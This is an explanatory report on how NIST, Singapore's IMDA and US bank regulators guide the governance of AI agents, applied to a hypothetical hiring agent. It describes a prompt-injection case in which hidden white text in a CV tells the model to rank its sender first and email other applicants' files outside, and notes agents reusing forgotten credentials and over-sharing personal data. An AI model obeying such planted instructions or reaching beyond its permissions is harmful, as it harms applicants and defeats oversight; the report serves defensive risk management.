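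Dayos's tiers are a sensible idea, but the company seems to have misjudged which actions are reversible. It counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but cannot undo what an intruder read in the meantime. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposed action, so an impostor could confirm it. Dayos audits a sample of these cases, but only afterwards.

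IMDA recommends that, once a company has chosen a suitable task, it limit the agent's tools and data, its freedom to choose steps, and how far damage can spread if it fails. IMDA says conventional software should enforce these limits wherever possible, and several companies told NIST the same. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define by fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second model may be the best filter.

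### What Singapore expects of the people responsible

IMDA suggests how to divide responsibility within an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams look for ways to attack them. Users follow the rules and report faults. The head of the hiring company would then be answerable for letting an agent reject applicants, and the product team for whether the approval step works.

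Suppliers are harder to manage. IMDA advises companies to settle obligations in the contract and to ask for specific features, such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool call. If the supplier cannot provide them, the company should look for another product, build its own or keep sensitive data away from the agent. This advice is more useful than a general statement that everyone shares responsibility, although a small customer with little bargaining power may have to settle for keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

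The framework is most specific about human approval. It suggests checkpoints before four kinds of action:

- *high-stakes actions*, such as final decisions in medicine or law
- *irreversible actions*, such as deleting data, making payments or sending communications
- *unusual behaviour*, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- *actions chosen by the user*, such as purchases above a certain amount

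The request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the company can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or rejecting them. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the action by default. That rule would have prevented the 60 unapproved rejections that the hiring agent sent while a recruiter was on holiday.

IMDA also wants companies to check whether reviewers pay attention, and proposes measuring how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Both figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A recruiter who overrules 1% of recommendations may be approving everything without reading it, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. Planting known errors in the agent's recommendations, as the company might do under Map 3.5, would show which is true.

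In one of IMDA's case studies, X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has people approve the agents' work at key stages, including shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to expect errors when a candidate has an unusual career or when there is little data about them. Recruiters also see match scores and reasons for each ranking.

These are good precautions with two weaknesses. IMDA itself warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so a convincing reason for a low rank may not be the real one. Reviewing only the shortlist also won't reveal wrongful rejections. If the agent picks 20 of 400 applicants, the recruiter would need to read at least a sample of the other 380 applications to find good candidates the agent missed.

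### How Singapore wants companies to test agents

Measure 2 of the NIST framework calls for tests but leaves their design to each organisation. IMDA lists four things to test in an agent: whether it completes the whole task, whether it follows company policy, whether it calls the right tools in the right order, and how it handles errors and unusual cases. IMDA also recommends repeating tests and examining every step as well as the final result.

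A trial by Google and several Singaporean agencies illustrates why the steps matter. They tested an agent that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In one task, it helped people apply for social assistance. The testers checked whether it would leave out personal details that the application did not need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. Its logged reasoning indicated that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on all the information it had. A test that checked only whether the agent had completed the form would have missed this.

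In another case, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested access to data through an internal agent at City Developments, a Singaporean property company, using seven staff accounts and four areas of the business. Testers with restricted accounts asked increasingly indirect questions about areas closed to them. For example, a member of the property staff might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised staff. The hiring company could use the same method to check whether a junior recruiter can get confidential records through its agent.

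Because tests cannot cover everything, IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It is now extending access to other agencies. When an agent is changed after release, IMDA suggests matching the review to the risk of the change. Rewording a prompt might need only a quick check, while switching to a new model could require a full review.

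The guidance on users is less detailed. IMDA tells companies to disclose that people are dealing with an agent and to name a human contact. It also warns that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work. That would weaken oversight, because a recruiter who no longer reads CVs will find it harder to spot a bad ranking. This part of the guidance is about people who use or interact with agents, so it may not cover an applicant who only receives a rejection letter, even though the applicant is the person most affected by it.

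### NIST's standards initiative, overlays and security profile

Singapore's framework cannot make the hiring company and its background-check firm identify agents in the same way. They need a common technical standard for that, and developing such standards is one purpose of the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched on 17 February 2026.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also planned meetings, starting in April, on what discourages particular industries from adopting AI. The initiative is a programme of work and contains no requirements for companies.

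NIST is also preparing security overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI systems. An overlay is more detailed than the AI framework. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes one as a fully specified set of controls with additional guidance. The project was originally called COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems). NIST renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" as the president's order requires.

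Two of the five planned overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for several agents working together. Neither is available. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases on the date of the name change. The project had released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026.

The hiring agent would not fit into any one of the five overlays. DHInsights gives résumé screening as an example of predictive AI, and workplace assistants that act on their own as an example of single agents. The hiring agent does both, and it also works with the background-check firm's agent, so the company might have to combine three overlays. These would still cover only security, because NIST designed the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent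 could therefore meet every control and still rank parents returning to work unfairly low.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, also called IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader. It adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and covers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile is meant to help a company decide which security outcomes to address first, while the overlays would help it choose and adapt the controls. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026 to prepare a fuller public draft. Because the profile applies to AI in general, it is a poor starting point for a company looking only for help with agents.

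### How a separate identity changes an agent's design

NIST's work on identity is the most useful of its agent projects so far. It began on 5 February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and which existing standards need to change. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

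NIST plans to follow it with a practical demonstration. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the demonstration will focus on agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. That is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't cover the background-check firm.

Two blog posts followed. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described bad habits that companies are repeating with agents, such as lending them employees' passwords. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed principles for designing identity systems. These posts are not formal guidelines, but NIST has finished one related set, issued in September, on protecting *access tokens*, which are pieces of data that a program presents to prove it has permission to do something (NIST, 2026).

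In the August post, NIST recommends giving agents separate identities and temporary permissions, with each identity tied to the person or system operating the agent. These measures would have made the log in Ana's case clear.

The easiest way to build the hiring agent is to store a permanent key to the HR database in its settings. The key works for every record and anyone who copies it can use it. Under NIST's advice, Ana's request to verify twelve applicants' qualifications could work like this:

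1. Ana signs in and selects the twelve applicants.
2. A permission server checks that both Ana and the agent may read those records. It gives the agent a token that names Ana, the agent, the twelve records and the HR database, and expires after 15 minutes.
3. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key that it never sends. The database checks the signature, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.
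4. A hidden instruction in a CV leads the model to request a thirteenth record. The database refuses because that record is not in the token.
5. The background-check firm's agent receives its own token, which covers only the applicants' names and qualifications.

The company now has to design the agent around specific tasks. Its software must work out which records a task needs before the model starts, and must respond sensibly when the database refuses a request, for example by asking Ana. She can approve a thirteenth record if there is a good reason. But if the first token is too narrow, she will receive so many approval requests that she may stop reading them.

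Much of the technology already exists. NIST mentions OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, and extensions to it that allow more detailed permissions and signed requests. Methods for safely passing Ana's authority along a chain of agents are less mature. Consumer services are an even harder case, because a shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

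Even a well-designed token only limits what the agent can reach, so the agent could still misjudge all twelve records it is permitted to read. NIST also warns that an agent with narrow permissions may find and use forgotten credentials elsewhere, so the company has to remove old keys from files and logs.

### What to do after an incident

The joint agency practices of October 2026 deal with incidents involving highly capable agents. A separate report, IR 8621, records what participants at a NIST workshop on 14 May said about current practices and gaps. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it includes incidents with no attacker. It does not give companies a procedure to follow.

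NIST lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas for future work. Both are difficult when several companies run parts of one system. If the hiring agent sends a wrongful rejection, the hiring company has the log of the agent's actions, but only the model's developer may know whether the model changed that morning. Until NIST updates its incident guidelines, the hiring company's contract should specify how long the developer keeps records of model changes and how quickly it must hand them over.

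### A proposal from industry

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed its own agentic profile, which does not carry NIST's authority. A supplier that advertises compliance with "the agentic profile" should specify whose profile it means. The Alliance also shares the abbreviation CSA with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, whose draft guidance on securing agents IMDA recommends for technical detail.

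### Which gaps remain

The new documents address most of the problems that agents cause for the general frameworks, but unevenly.

| Problem | Best guidance so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which actions need approval | IMDA's four kinds of checkpoint | A way to set the threshold for a particular use |
| Finding out who acted | NIST's advice on separate identities and short-lived tokens | A finished standard that works between companies |
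| Testing an agent | IMDA's list of what to test, with cases | A pass mark, or results that buyers can compare |
| Recognising attacks | NIST's draft catalogue of attacks and defences, open for comment until 18 December 2026 | A final version, and the practice guides that NIST wants to base on it |
| Learning how a rented model works | IMDA's advice on what to ask suppliers | Any duty on the supplier to answer |
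| Handling harm without an attacker | The joint practices of October 2026 | Updated general guidelines for ordinary business agents |

Singapore's framework is complete enough to use, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Its case studies come mostly from companies describing their own products, and few compare results with what happened before. For example, Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA gives no error rate for the agent. The cases are therefore most useful to companies as ideas to test.

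### Where the guidance disagrees

IMDA and NIST differ most on how much to rely on human approval. IMDA builds its oversight around checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, such as sending communications. In its August post, NIST raises the problem of approval fatigue, as Anthropic does, and compares it to an attack in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. NIST prefers to narrow the agent's permissions, and also mentions having a person approve a plan once before the agent starts.

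The difference is partly one of emphasis, since IMDA also warns about fatigue and calls constant oversight impractical. But the difference affects the design. If the hiring company reads IMDA's example literally, a recruiter must approve all 400 letters in a recruitment round. Over a four-hour afternoon, that leaves 36 seconds per letter, too little to read a CV. If the company relies on permissions alone, every letter will go to the right address, but wrongful rejections will still be sent.

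NIST's approach is better for the 20 interview invitations, because a program can check the address and wording, and the company can apologise for a mistaken invitation. IMDA's is better for the 380 rejections, because the decision may be wrong and no access rule can detect that. The company would have to give recruiters enough time to review the rejections, even if this removes much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

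IMDA's guidance and NIST's post also differ on whether one agent may pass its authority to another. IMDA says permissions should generally be non-transferable. NIST's post discusses emerging methods that let each agent in a chain pass narrower permissions to the next. Issuing a new, narrower token to the background-check firm's agent satisfies both, but the hiring company's permission server has to recognise that agent first, which the two companies would currently have to arrange between themselves.

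## How would a company apply the frameworks to a hiring agent?

Suppose the hiring company receives 50,000 applications a year, 400 for each of 125 vacancies, and interviews 20 people per vacancy. For each vacancy, the agent narrows the applications to a longlist of about 150, ranks the longlist and proposes 20 people to interview. The company has built the agent but not launched it. Four people divide the work of assessing it: the chief executive, the head of recruitment, the lead engineer, and a finance analyst who did not help build the agent.

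| Step | Decision | Who decides | Record | Match in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Which letters the agent may send alone | Chief executive | AI policy | A.2.2, AI policy |
| Govern | Who answers for what, including the model's developer | Chief executive | List of roles; supplier contract | A.3.2, roles; A.10.3, suppliers |
| Map | What the agent may reach | Lead engineer | List of tools, permissions and data | A.4.3 and A.4.4, data and tools |
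| Map | Who it could harm, and how | Head of recruitment | Impact assessment | A.5.2 to A.5.5, impact assessment |
| Map | How many errors are acceptable | Chief executive | Risk criteria | Clause 6.1, risk planning |
| Measure | Whether the agent stays within those limits | Analyst | Test plan and results | A.6.2.4, verification and validation |
| Manage | Which controls to add | Head of recruitment | Treatment plan | Clause 6.1.3, risk treatment |
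| Manage | Whether to launch with the remaining risk | Chief executive | Signed acceptance | Clause 6.1.3, risk treatment |
| Manage | When to stop the agent or test it again | Lead engineer | Monitoring and incident logs | A.6.2.6, monitoring; A.6.2.8, event logs |

The company can check some of these matches against NIST's crosswalk to the final draft of the standard. The crosswalk pairs Govern 1.3, on fitting the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance, with clause 6.1. The company can also use one impact assessment record for several NIST subcategories. *Documentation of AI system impact assessments*, from myctrl.tools, maps the ISO guidance on recording these assessments to seven subcategories, including those on intended purpose, the cost of errors and residual risk.

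### Govern: setting the limits before the tests

The chief executive decides that the agent may send interview invitations on its own, but that a recruiter must approve every rejection. She also sets two limits before anyone runs a test, so that the results cannot influence them:

- No more than 0.1% of applications, or 50 a year, may lead to a letter that contradicts the recruiter's decision.
- No more than 60 applicants a year may miss an interview because the agent misjudged them and the recruiter did not notice.

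Both numbers are judgements, but the company can compare them with its current performance. If recruiters working without the agent overlook about 100 good candidates a year, a limit of 60 requires an improvement.

The list of roles should also name who approves the impact assessment. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard, pairs Govern 2, on accountability, with the standard's sections on allocating responsibilities and on approval. The head of recruitment writes the assessment and wants the agent to succeed, so the chief executive approves the assessment.

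Under Govern 6.2, the company plans for what to do if the model's developer has an outage or withdraws a version early. In either case, recruiters do the agent's work by hand, starting with the vacancies that close soonest. Govern 1.7 covers retiring the agent, which will require the lead engineer to cancel its permissions and delete its keys and stored notes.

### Map: what the agent can reach and how it could fail

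The lead engineer lists every tool.

| Tool | What the agent may do | Data involved | Who a mistake could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application store | Read the applications for one vacancy | CVs and letters written by strangers | Applicants |
| HR database | Read the records of applicants who have worked for the company | Job history and appraisals | Current and former staff |
| Ranking table | Write a rank and a reason | Judgements about named people | Applicants, and managers who miss a good hire |
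| Background-check service | Send names and qualifications | Personal data that leaves the company | Applicants |
| Mail program | Request an invitation or a rejection | Names, addresses and decisions | Applicants |

The head of recruitment then traces three possible failures from cause to harm.

A company could cause an unfair ranking by instructing the model to prefer "steady recent experience". An accountant applies after three years at home with small children, and the agent leaves her off the longlist. Its stated reason, that her experience is less recent than other applicants', is true. Ana, the recruiter, has 380 rejections to check and approves this one. Every program has worked as designed and every log entry looks normal. Someone has to compare many applications to detect the pattern.

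An applicant could hide instructions in his CV as white text on a white page, telling the model to rank him first and email the other applicants' files to an outside address. If the model obeys both instructions, the mail program blocks the email, but the false ranking stands. Ana may notice a weak candidate at the top of the list when she prepares the interviews. She is less likely to notice the applicant he pushed from 20th place to 21st, who gets a rejection.

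An agent could also send a rejection in error simply because two applicants share a name. Suppose both are called Maria Silva. Ana approves an interview for one and a rejection for the other, but the agent looks up the address by name and sends the rejection to the wrong Maria. Ana could not have caught the mistake when she approved the decision, because both the decision and the name she saw were correct. A conventional program that looks up the address by application number would prevent it.

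Map 5.1 calls for an estimate of each failure's likelihood and size. The company has little basis for these estimates before testing, so it should write "unknown" where it can't support one and let the analyst replace that entry.

### Measure: how many tests are enough?

The analyst runs past applications through a copy of the agent whose mail program saves the letters instead of sending them. The copy has the same tools, permissions and model version as the agent the company plans to launch, because NIST asks in Measure 2.3 for conditions similar to real use.

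A program can easily detect contradictory letters by comparing each one with the recruiter's recorded decision. The analyst finds none in 300 trials. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. In 50,000 applications a year, that would mean up to 500 contradictory letters, ten times the chief executive's limit.

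To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the analyst needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one trial fails and the engineer leaves the software unchanged, the analyst needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same bound. If the engineer fixes the fault, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested different software.

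This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the test applications resemble those the agent will receive. Suppose the analyst creates 300 applications by changing the names on ten CVs. The agent may treat all 30 versions of a CV alike, so the test could provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten clean trials would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

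Hidden instructions break these assumptions in a different way, because attackers look for wording that works and reuse it rather than submitting random text. If the agent resists 3,000 planted instructions, that result applies only to similar instructions, so the company cannot conclude that fewer than one attack in a thousand will succeed. This is another reason to limit what the agent can do if it is fooled.

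The analyst also calculates how errors accumulate across the steps of a task. The agent takes twelve steps to process an application, from opening the file to requesting a letter. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all twelve succeed about 89% of the time (0.99^12). Around 5,700 applications a year would then contain at least one error. For all twelve steps to succeed 99.9% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.992% of the time.

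Here too, the errors are probably not independent. One badly scanned CV may cause errors in reading, lookup and ranking. When errors cluster like this, fewer applications contain them, so more than 89% of applications could be free of errors, though never more than 99%. If no two errors fell in the same application, the figure would be 88%. Since some errors are harmless and others change the outcome, the analyst has to test complete applications as well as single steps.

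Judging the ranking takes much more work. Two experienced recruiters separately read all 4,000 applications from ten past vacancies without seeing the agent's choices, then agree on whom they would have interviewed. At three minutes per application, the reading takes each recruiter five weeks. On average, the agent leaves out two of the 20 people they chose for each vacancy, or 250 people a year. The recruiters may be wrong about some of these people, so the analyst also records how often the two disagreed at first.

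### What does a selection ratio of 0.67 mean?

The analyst next compares selection rates for women and men. In a test round with 200 women and 200 men, the agent longlists 60 women and 90 men. The rates are 30% and 45%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.67.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal bodies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for such ratios. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disproportionate disadvantage to one group (EEOC, 2024). The agent's ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8, so it fails this test. The employer may still be within the law if it can justify the procedure as related to the job.

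The guidelines make an exception for small numbers. If the analyst had tested 20 women and 20 men and the agent had chosen six of the women and nine of the men, the ratio would also be 0.67. But even if the agent treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in three. With 200 in each group, that probability is about one in 500.

The agencies also look at the whole hiring process first and usually examine its parts only if the overall result shows adverse impact. If women and men got interviews at similar rates, the agencies would not normally take enforcement action over the longlist alone. The company should still investigate, because a later step that hides a fault in the longlist may not always do so. The company also needs other tests for age and disability, which the guidelines do not cover.

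The rule's federal status is now uncertain. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel described the guidelines as "still in effect today" but concluded that they are unconstitutional. It objected mainly that they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It accepted that statistics can be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

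The EEOC plans to go further and rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

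Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC has also withdrawn a 2023 document that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, and has cut many of the statisticians and economists who help build adverse-impact cases. But Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, still applies to AI hiring tools, according to the National Law Review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies think the Justice Department's reasoning conflicts with many years of Supreme Court decisions. A ratio of 0.67 is therefore still a good reason to investigate, but no ratio rules out a lawsuit.

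To look for the cause, the analyst copies the CVs of women with career breaks, removes the breaks and runs the agent again. If many of them now reach the longlist, the instruction about steady recent experience is a likely cause. The company should delete that instruction unless the job requires such experience, then repeat the whole comparison.

The company should not raise every woman's score, because that would treat applicants differently because of their sex. Even changing a neutral rule may carry some legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and cites a court that applied similar reasoning to sex. The company should therefore record its job-related reason for the change and take legal advice.

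### Manage: choosing controls and accepting what remains

The head of recruitment compares five controls with the three failures.

| Control | Unfair ranking | Hidden instruction | Rejection sent in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | No effect | Keeps the files inside the company, but the ranking can still change | Prevents mix-ups if the mail program uses application numbers |
| Human approval before rejections | Catches some misjudged applicants | May catch the person who was pushed off the list | Misses the mix-up between the two Marias |
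| Logs | Let the analyst compare groups | Show which document came before the odd request | Show where the mix-up began |
| A way to stop the agent | Limits how many people it affects | Limits how many people it affects | Limits how many people it affects |
| Retesting after a model change | Finds new differences between groups | Finds some new weaknesses | Finds new errors in a large enough test |

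Human approval is the most expensive control. The company sends 47,500 rejections a year, and checking each one for three minutes takes 2,375 hours, the work of about one and a half full-time recruiters. If the company will not pay for those hours, it should not list human approval as a control.

The stop control takes little work to set up. Ana and the lead engineer can each cut off the agent's access to the mail program. They do so after any contradictory letter or any sign that the agent has followed an instruction in a CV. They practise this before launch, and the rehearsal would probably reveal that letters already in the queue must be stopped too.

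When the developer changes the model, the lead engineer keeps the old version running while the analyst repeats the 3,000 automated trials and the comparison between groups. If the developer retires the old version before the new one passes, the recruiters take over under the contingency plan. The recruiters also read the applications for one vacancy, because repeating the five-week reading exercise for each new version would be impractical. That could reveal a large decline in the agent's judgement but might miss a small one.

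To estimate the remaining risk, the analyst hides 100 known misjudgements among the agent's proposed rejections, and the recruiters catch 80. If they also catch 80% of the 250 real misjudgements a year, 50 people will still miss an interview they should have had. But because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from 33 to 72, so it may exceed the limit of 60.

The chief executive keeps the limit and asks for a larger test. The recruiters catch 400 of 500 planted errors, which narrows the range to between 42 and 59. That is just within the limit if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the figure of 250 is right. Both assumptions are uncertain, so she approves a launch for a quarter of the vacancies.

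She signs a statement accepting the risks that remain at full scale, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires: about 50 missed interviews a year, up to 50 contradictory letters, and an unknown number of rankings distorted by hidden instructions. Applicants have no say in this decision, so the company tells them how to ask for a recruiter to review a rejection. The company can also use these appeals to check its estimate of missed interviews. If 40 appeals succeed in the first six months, with only a quarter of the vacancies involved, the estimate of 50 a year was far too low.

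### Can a score or a program do this work?

Several researchers have tried to make the frameworks quicker to apply. In their TrustX method, Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. An agent that scores 3 on any dimension, or is fully autonomous, goes in the highest of three tiers. The recommended controls for that tier include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and the board may have to approve the agent.

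The rule about a single 3 is sensible because averages can hide a serious risk. One of the paper's examples, a decision support tool that handles regulated data, averages only 1.42. That is below the paper's cut-off of 1.5 for medium risk, but the tool's 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier. The average never changes the tier under the published rules, because an agent with any score of 2 is already at least medium risk and one with only 1s averages 1. The worst score therefore decides the tier unless the agent's autonomy level raises it.

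The hiring agent belongs in the top tier because it handles regulated personal data and sends letters that nobody can take back. It would stay there even with all five controls, since human approval does not make HR records less sensitive. The company can use the tier to decide how closely to examine the agent, but not to judge whether the controls work.

Liu and colleagues scored only hypothetical, typical agents. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and their scores for transaction agents illustrate the problem. They define these agents as able to carry out financial or commercial actions, yet score them 1 for authority to act, which means "read-only or advisory", and 1 for reversibility. They did not test whether two assessors would give the same agent the same scores, or whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm.

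Quintino and colleagues tested real models with 20 prompts designed to expose security faults in generated code. Two people rated the answers, but the researchers kept only the agreed scores, so nobody can calculate how often the raters differed. Both models had problems. One followed a planted instruction. Its cloud-based rival handled 15 of the 20 prompts safely without special instructions, but a mandatory condition on data location remained unresolved for Brazilian users. A strict reading of the method might rule out both models for a Brazilian company. The test is also small. Even a model with 20 clean results could have a failure rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence, under the same assumptions as the analyst's trials. The study tested models that write code, so it provides little evidence about agents that send letters.

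More ambitiously, *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes a software platform that governs agents while they run and is organised around NIST's four functions. Agents on the platform can reach the outside world only through a gateway, which checks each request against lists of permitted actions and limits on their frequency, carries it out if it passes, and logs the result. A separate monitoring agent, running on a different model, reviews the plans of high-risk agents. Other programs look for leaks of personal data and unusual behaviour, and score what they find. A controlling agent then decides whether to record the problem, alert someone or cut off the offending agent's network access.

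The gateway is a good defence against the hidden instruction, because it could refuse to send applicants' files to an unknown address. It might not stop the letter to the wrong Maria Silva, since both addresses are legitimate. The unfair ranking would probably get through as well, because the checks look for leaks, toxic text, endless loops and unusual behaviour, and an agent that ranks parents lower every day is doing what it usually does.

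A company should correct some of the paper's governance material before using it. The table of roles makes the controlling agent responsible for the human approval points and its own kill-switch thresholds, with an executive accountable. The hiring company should give those responsibilities to the lead engineer instead. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 also cites clauses 8.5, 8.6 and 8.7, but clause 8 of the published standard ends at 8.4.

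Huang and colleagues released a prototype and show screenshots of it, but they report no experiments. They do not measure how many attacks the platform stops, how often it blocks legitimate work, or how fast its "millisecond kill-switch" acts. The platform uses a language model to translate laws and company policies into rules that software can enforce, but they do not test whether the translations are correct. If the hiring company adopted the platform, the analyst would have to run the 3,000 trials again with the gateway in place, and a lawyer would have to read the translated rules.

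## How do bank regulators use the frameworks?

American banks answer to *examiners*, who work for federal or state regulators. Examiners inspect a bank's records, question its managers and can demand changes. They can ask about the subjects a voluntary framework covers, but they cannot penalise a bank merely for not following the framework. By contrast, no official routinely asks the hiring company how it chose its limits.

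The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shares federal bank supervision with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group in September published questions, documents and risk tiers for its examiners.

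### The Treasury's version of the NIST framework

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a glossary of AI terms. More than 100 financial institutions worked on the framework, and NIST and other agencies contributed, according to the official description quoted in Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*.

The Treasury framework keeps NIST's four functions and their categories and subcategories, and adds 230 *control objectives*, according to KPMG. A control objective states what a control should achieve. There are about three for each of the 72 subcategories in NIST's Core, on average. The objectives partly address the complaint that NIST's text is too general, but a bank still has to design the controls itself.

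Few banks need all 230 objectives at once. A bank fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, then consults a matrix that sorts the objectives by stage of adoption, so that its risk management can grow with its use of AI, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A small bank with one purchased chatbot would start with fewer objectives than a bank that runs agents throughout its payments business. But the stage describes the whole institution, and a single use can be riskier than is typical for that stage. If the small bank's only AI system can move customers' money, the bank should consider objectives beyond those for its stage.

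ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls the framework "soft law" that creates no new legal obligations. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) overstates the framework's authority by comparing it to a new sheriff. ZwillGen still expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contracts, even where no regulator formally adopts it.

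A bank's own policies are one way the Treasury's objectives could come up in an examination. If a bank copies a testing objective into its AI policy and then launches an agent without the tests, an examiner can ask why the bank broke its own policy, without mentioning the Treasury. A bank should therefore adopt only the objectives it intends to meet and record why it left out the others.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

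In April 2011, long before bank regulators wrote about agents, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on the risk of faulty models. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a bank can test a model before use, monitor it afterwards and keep an inventory of its models. It also describes *effective challenge*, which is criticism of a model by experts with enough independence and standing to get it changed. The amount of scrutiny depends on what the model is for and how much of the business relies on it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

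A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing such models as "novel and rapidly evolving." The exclusion is new, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to SR 11-7, which is more than a decade older than today's agents.

The footnote tells banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to decide which controls suit any tool outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell correctly concludes from this that generative and agentic tools are still subject to the general expectations that apply to banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is also right that bankers have to work out most of the details themselves.

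SR 26-2 can cover one part of a product but not another. Suppose a lending agent collects an applicant's documents, reads the income from a payslip and sends it to a conventional credit-scoring model. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent. The bank could validate the scoring model carefully and still refuse a good applicant because the agent misread the payslip, so it should also test the two together.

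SR 26-2 also excludes simple software that follows fixed rules, because it defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A basic program that sends payments automatically may therefore fall outside the guidance, even though a fault in it could cost more than one in a sophisticated forecast.

The agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had not yet done so as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

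### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the new federal term for artificial intelligence. The OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners and describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers other systems. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

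The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An agent breaking a consumer protection rule is a compliance risk, and an agent that stops working is an operational risk. A bank may write a separate *risk appetite* for AI, a statement of how much AI risk its board will accept, but it does not need one.

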